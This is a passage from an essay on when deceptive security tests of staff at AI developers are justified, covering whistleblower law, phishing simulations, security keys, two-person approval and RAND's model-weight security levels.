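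Works councils, which employees elect to represent them, can partly solve the problem of consent. Section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives a council a say over technical systems that can monitor staff's behaviour or performance, and software that records who clicked would normally count. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The council can examine the lures, the limits and the use of the data while other staff know only that tests occur. Its members have special protection against dismissal, so they can refuse more freely than an individual employee can. A Californian company could set up a similar panel voluntarily, though its members would be less independent without legal protection.

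Of the legal protections for staff, those against discipline vary most from place to place. A Californian company could usually dismiss an engineer for clicking on a fake email, while a German court would probably ask why a warning wasn't enough. An employer can give staff in every country the same protection by promising, as San Diego did, that the exercise won't affect their employment.

### Fake regulators and journalists

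A spy might pose as a regulator or a journalist, so a company could have a legitimate reason to test how its staff respond. But the test could frighten people out of reporting real dangers.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer can't punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. They need only reasonable cause to believe that their information shows such a danger or violation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. Other employees must rely on more general laws, such as section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects people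 who report lawbreaking to the government.

A tester might phone a safety researcher and claim to be an investigator from the attorney general's office. If the researcher said that the company had skipped a test required by its own published safety framework, the security team would record a leak of confidential information. But the law might have protected the same disclosure to a real investigator, so the company could be marking the researcher down for lawful conduct.

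The company would also have learned who was willing to report it. If it later passed that person over for promotion, the decision could look like retaliation. Section 1102.5 forbids retaliation even when the employer only believes that an employee may go to the authorities. The test would do wider damage once colleagues heard about it, because they might not answer a call from a real investigator.

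Posing as an official can be a crime in itself. US federal law forbids people to pretend to be federal officers and act in that role, even with an employer's permission. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, also forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting possible securities violations to it.

Tests that use a fake journalist are a less clear case. SB 53 doesn't list journalists among the people to whom employees can make protected disclosures, and British and EU law protect disclosures to the press only under strict conditions, so such a test may be lawful in many places. But it would teach staff, including those who had already tried every official channel, that any reporter might work for their employer. An AI developer should rule out both pretexts in its published policy and should never send a phishing email that imitates its own anonymous reporting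 channel.

### When deception is justified

These arguments suggest five conditions for a deceptive test. The company should need to learn something it can't learn without deception. The value of the answer should be in proportion to the intrusion. Staff should know the limits in advance. Nobody should suffer lasting harm, including to their career. Everyone involved should get an explanation afterwards. The first and last conditions, and part of the fourth, resemble the APA's rules on deception. Those rules don't require participants to know in advance that deception is possible, an omission that Miller and colleagues criticise.

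One example of justified deception is a phishing test that measures how soon the 50 people with access to an AI developer's model weights report a fake request to view a shared document. The company can't warn them that the email is coming, because people who expect it will report it sooner. The result could show whether the security team would have time to act, and the test takes a few minutes of each person's time and perhaps causes some embarrassment. The company tells staff in its policy that such tests occur, and it rules out lures about pay, health and family. It gives managers no names, deletes individual records after a month, and explains the test to all 50 people within a week. The test would no longer be justified if the company used the results to decide whom to promote.

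In a fake bribery test, a tester who claims to represent a foreign investor offers a researcher $50,000 for a training recipe. The company needs to know whether the researcher is loyal, but a staged offer is too inaccurate to show this. The intrusion is therefore out of proportion to what the company would learn, and the offer might also entrap the researcher.

Lasting harm is the hardest problem, and advance notice wouldn't solve it. San Diego could make and keep a promise that failing a phishing test wouldn't affect anyone's job. A company can't credibly promise the same about a staged bribe, because it would be unlikely to keep trusting someone with the model weights after he had agreed to sell them. Debriefing would do little to reassure a researcher who knew that his employer had seen him say yes.

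Testing whether employees report an offer comes much closer to meeting the conditions than testing whether they accept it, because the company can promise that anyone who doesn't report it will get only a reminder. The company should still get employees' agreement to this kind of test in advance, and tell them the truth within a few days so they don't spend weeks wondering who the stranger was.

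## Getting the same protection with less deception

If deception is acceptable only when a company can't get what it needs honestly, the company has to try honest methods first. Some block the attack, so it matters less who would fall for it. Others teach or measure much of what a deceptive exercise does, but with the staff's knowledge.

### Security keys and passkeys

Many phishing emails are designed to steal passwords. Requiring staff to also enter a one-time code from their phone helps less than it seems to, because an attacker can collect both the password and the code through a fake login page, then enter them on the real page before the code expires.

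A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer. A passkey does the same job from a phone or laptop. Both tie each login to the genuine site:

1. When an engineer registers her key with the company's login page, the key creates a pair of linked numbers. The site stores the public number, and the private number is never sent to it.
2. Each time she logs in, the site sends a new random challenge.
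3. Her browser passes the challenge to the key, along with the address of the site it is actually connected to.
4. The key finds the private number for that address and uses it to sign the challenge.
5. The site checks the signature against the public number and lets her in.

On a fake page, the browser gives the key the fake address. The key has no private number for that address, so it can't sign anything. Forwarding a challenge from the real site doesn't help the attacker, because the address still won't match. Even an engineer who is fooled by the page has nothing reusable to give the attacker.

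Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026), in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, built two attacks on passkeys. One used a corrupted key that generated numbers the attacker already knew. The other changed which certificates the victim's browser trusted, so it accepted a fake site as the real one. Both require the attacker to tamper with the victim's equipment first, and Berladskyy and Aßmuth conclude that passkeys are largely as phishing-resistant as their makers claim.

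Security keys stopped a real attack on Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company (Cloudflare, 2022). In July 2022, at least 76 employees received text messages within a minute, with a link to a copy of the company's login page. Three employees entered their passwords, which the page immediately relayed to the attackers. The attackers tried the passwords on the real site but failed to log in, because every Cloudflare employee needs a security key to do so.

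Staff started reporting the texts within about a minute. The security team warned everyone eight minutes later and reset the stolen passwords 47 minutes after the first reports. An attacker with a one-time code could have logged in long before the reset, so even prompt reporting may not protect an account that relies on codes.

A very similar attack compromised another technology company, Twilio, at around the same time. Cloudflare doesn't say how Twilio's staff logged in, so the two companies can't be fairly compared. Cloudflare also sells some of the products it credits with helping. But its login records show that the security key requirement blocked login attempts made with correct passwords, so there is little doubt that this requirement stopped the attackers.

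Google began requiring security keys in early 2017. By July 2018 it had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" among its more than 85,000 employees, a spokesperson told KrebsOnSecurity (2018). Google gave no figure for earlier years, and it couldn't count takeovers that nobody noticed. Still, this is far more encouraging than the 1.7-point improvement from training in San Diego. If an AI developer required security keys and five of the 50 people with access to its model weights typed their passwords into a fake page, the attacker couldn't log in with those passwords.

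### What keys leave open

A key protects the login but not what happens afterwards. In a 2026 campaign that Microsoft investigated, attackers sent people to Microsoft's genuine login page and tricked them into approving the attackers' session. They abused a feature meant for devices such as televisions and printers, which can't easily show a login page. A passkey doesn't prevent this, because the victim is on the genuine site. The attacker receives a token, the digital pass that keeps someone logged in, without needing the password.

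The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) warns that a subscription kit now lets less skilled attackers steal such tokens. Microsoft recommends blocking the feature wherever a company doesn't need it. An administrator can do that once for the whole company, which is much more reliable than teaching thousands of people to recognise the trick.

Malicious software is another gap. After collecting a password and code, the fake Cloudflare page would have downloaded a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. None of Cloudflare's employees got that far, and the company says its security software would have blocked the installation. Without such a block, the attacker could have used a computer that was already logged in.

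Engineers also lose their keys, and if the help desk will register a new one for anyone who sounds like the right engineer, an attacker can phone the help desk instead of emailing the engineer. Keys also don't prevent a researcher from explaining a training method to a friendly stranger.

### Limiting what one insider can do

Staged offers are a poor way to find disloyal employees. Two-person approval reduces the damage such employees can do, even if nobody identifies them. Under this rule, a second authorised person must agree before anyone copies the model weights or changes the code that protects them.

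Suppose that each person with access has an independent 2 percent chance of being disloyal, as in Sella Nevo's example.

| People with access | Chance that at least one is disloyal | Chance that at least two are disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 20 | 33% | 6% |

If one disloyal person is enough to steal the weights, a company with 50 people on its access list has a 64 percent chance of having a potential thief. Requiring two people and cutting the list to 20 reduces the chance that it includes enough disloyal people to 6 percent. Those two would still have to find each other, and either could be reported for asking the wrong colleague. The two-person rule may also protect staff from coercion, since threatening one engineer is less useful if she can't deliver the weights alone.

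The calculation holds only if approvers check what they approve. A busy colleague who agrees to everything would approve a thief's request too. An attacker who controls two employees' computers could also make a request from one and approve it from the other. RAND (2024) therefore suggests, at the fourth of its five security levels, a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect, so that other people have time to see the change and block it.

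RAND also proposes restricting access to the model weights. At its third level, at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights, and only through a system that limits how much data comes out. At most 50 may work with the weights directly, on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies.

The output limit can be very effective. The trillion-number model in the staged theft took about four and a half hours to copy over a fast connection. A thief could compress it to about 500 gigabytes and probably still have a useful model. RAND suggests a possible quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. At that rate, one thief would need almost 42 years to copy the compressed model, and ten working together would need about four.

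Some of the experts RAND interviewed said that the weights can't be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about whether output limits work and how much such limits would disrupt research. RAND acknowledges that many popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights, so researchers would have to give up those tools or use them on an isolated network.

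Research knowledge is harder to protect this way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartments, so that people know only what their own work requires. At their fourth level, access to the most sensitive insights also requires two people, and a spy hired by the developer should be able to reach only one area of research. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas, so strict compartments could slow the work they protect. Compartments also can't stop people from repeating what they have already learned.

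### Announced phishing drills

Matt Linton, the Google critic of simulated phishing, proposed a replacement in Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024). He compares phishing tests to early fire evacuation tests, some of which surprised people and were more likely to injure them than to improve their chances in a fire. Survival rates began to improve as buildings improved, with wider doors and lighted exit signs, and announced training replaced surprise tests.

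In Linton's "phishing fire drill", staff receive an email that begins "Hello! I am a Phishing Email" and states that it is a drill. It describes what a real attacker might ask for, links to advice and explains how to report a suspicious message. Staff complete the drill by reporting the email. The company records how many people report it, how long the first report takes to arrive and to reach the security team, and how many reports have come in after one, four, eight and 24 hours.

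The drill also avoids the filter exceptions that simulated phishing needs. Linton warns that someone could forget to remove these exceptions, leaving a way in for real attackers.

One weakness of the fire comparison is that people in a burning building usually know they should leave, whereas a good phishing email gives its reader no reason to report it. Linton's drill lets staff practise reporting phishing emails but not noticing them. Its timings show how quickly people complete a small task when asked, so they can't predict how soon someone would report a real attack. They can show that the reporting button works and that the security team can handle many reports at once.

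Linton reports no trial results. His email would at least remind staff that phishing exists, which may be most of what simulated phishing achieves.

### What British guidance recommends

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also says that companies often put too much weight on training, especially simulated phishing, and that no training can teach people to spot every attack. *Phishing attacks*, its guidance as of April 2024, recommends four layers of defence: keeping phishing emails away from staff, helping staff to recognise and report them, limiting the damage when someone clicks, and responding quickly.

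NCSC warns that punishing people for clicking on a fake email "starts to resemble entrapment", and tells employers to consult their human resources department before running a test. It also suggests counting reports as well as clicks, because a company that praises a low number of problems encourages people to keep quiet about them.

As an alternative, the NCSC mentions companies that have staff write their own phishing emails, sometimes as a friendly competition. This teaches people how persuasion works without making the security team their adversary. At an AI developer, a research team could spend an hour writing the email most likely to fool its own members. The security team would get a list of convincing lures without having to send any to staff.

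This advice does not rule out phishing tests. ITPro's *Businesses are too often 'seduced' by the attractive lure of phishing tests* reports that NCSC considers a test effective only if the employer designs it to answer a very specific question. A booklet from NPSA, the UK's National Protective Security Authority, gives examples, such as whether staff have become more or less susceptible over time and whether some kinds of phishing fool them more than others. NCSC's advice rests on expert judgement, and its guidance gives no measured effects for the alternatives it recommends.

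### Volunteers, tabletop exercises and rewards

A company could ask for volunteers who agree that someone may approach them under a false identity during the next three months. Volunteers would know the limits of the exercise and could withdraw at any time. This would suit intrusive scenarios, such as a long dinner with a supposed investor, that would be hard to justify with staff who hadn't agreed.

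Volunteers would be more alert than their colleagues and probably more interested in security, so a good result would be weak evidence about everyone else. But if volunteers who are expecting an approach still give away details of a training method, their colleagues probably would too. Nobody seems to have published results from an exercise of this kind at a technology company.

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an emergency talk through an invented one. A moderator might tell them that someone is copying the model weights, then announce half an hour later that the thief can read their messages. The discussion can show that nobody knows who is allowed to disconnect a server, or that two executives each expect the other to call the police. The NCSC offers a free online tool, Exercise in a Box, for companies new to these exercises.

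In a tabletop exercise, people describe what they think they would do. A manager will say that he would answer his phone, but he might not at 20:30 on a Friday. The company can check this without faking a theft by calling him then, recording whether he answers, and telling him that it is testing the phone list.

Rewards are meant to increase reporting directly, but there is little evidence that they work. Chocolates made no measurable difference in the 2024 ETH Zurich study. Cash might do more, but it could also lead to many doubtful reports for the security team to handle. NCSC recommends telling people quickly what happened after their report. This takes little effort and is consistent with the finding that Swiss employees reported more after the security team confirmed a correct report.

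Not blaming staff for mistakes may encourage reporting more than a prize does. Cloudflare encourages its staff to report anything suspicious, even though more than 90 percent of reports turn out to be harmless, and it didn't reprimand the three employees who gave away their passwords. One incident can't show that this policy caused the fast reports, but a company can adopt the policy without deceiving or paying anyone.

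### The methods compared

| Method | What it reveals | What it misses | Cost to staff | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated phishing | Unprompted clicks and reports | Attacks by other routes | Embarrassment, some distrust | Strong as a measure; large trials find little benefit from training pages |
| Staged approach | Whether staff check and report strangers | How they would respond to long or high-stakes recruitment | Intrusion; possible entrapment if it includes an offer | Weak; mostly from guards, police and single cases |
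| Surprise drill | Real response times and confusion | How a different team or attack would turn out | Stress, sometimes severe | Weak; case reports and small hospital studies |
| Security keys | Blocked logins with a correct password | Stolen sessions, malicious software, talk | Carrying a key | Fairly strong; a known mechanism and consistent company reports |
| Two-person approval and narrow access | Requests that a colleague refuses | Careless approvers, remembered ideas | Slower research | Expert judgement |
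| Announced phishing drill | Whether staff can report | Whether they would notice an attack | A few minutes | No known trial |
| Volunteer exercise | Weaknesses even in alert people | How other staff behave | Low, since people choose it | No known trial |
| Tabletop exercise | Gaps in the plan | What people do under pressure | A few hours | Mostly expert advice |
| Reporting rewards | Attacks that staff notice | Attacks that nobody notices | Low | One trial found no effect from chocolates |

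### What only deception can show

Open exercises can't show what staff do unprompted. Staff may know the reporting rule and pass the announced drill, but still fail to report a strange recruiter because they are busy or don't want to look foolish. Real attacks do reveal unprompted behaviour, as the one on Cloudflare did, but a company can't schedule them and may never hear about the recruiters nobody reports.

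Monitoring poses the same problem. A company can test much of its equipment openly. RAND recommends checking that the protected system is still isolated by running software inside it that keeps trying to contact the internet. It also recommends giving employee credentials to a red team to see how far an insider could get. But an alarm is useless if the analyst dismisses it as a fault, and an analyst who knows that a test is due on Friday will take Friday's alarms more seriously. Without a surprise test, the company might lose its weights to a thief before it learns that its analysts ignore alarms.

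RAND's security levels include some deception alongside technical controls. At the second level, the security team sends staff phishing emails to identify and educate those who don't follow the rules. At the third, it ideally stages attacks to check whether staff report them. The fourth includes occasional integrity tests of employees. RAND supports these tests on the ground that some kinds have deterred misconduct, though it says it is unclear how well they predict behaviour.

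Tests of reporting are the easiest of these exercises to defend, because the company can't reliably observe the same behaviour without deception. Since RAND wrote, the San Diego trial has weakened the case for using simulated phishing to educate staff. Integrity tests are the hardest to defend because they produce false alarms.

A company that keeps some deceptive tests doesn't need many. If it sends a simulated phishing email to all 2,000 of its staff every month, it tries to deceive people 24,000 times a year. If it mainly wants to know its reporting rate, it could test 200 randomly chosen people twice a year and estimate the rate each time to within about seven percentage points. That is 400 attempts a year, one-sixtieth as many, and the company could send everyone Linton's announced email in the other ten months.
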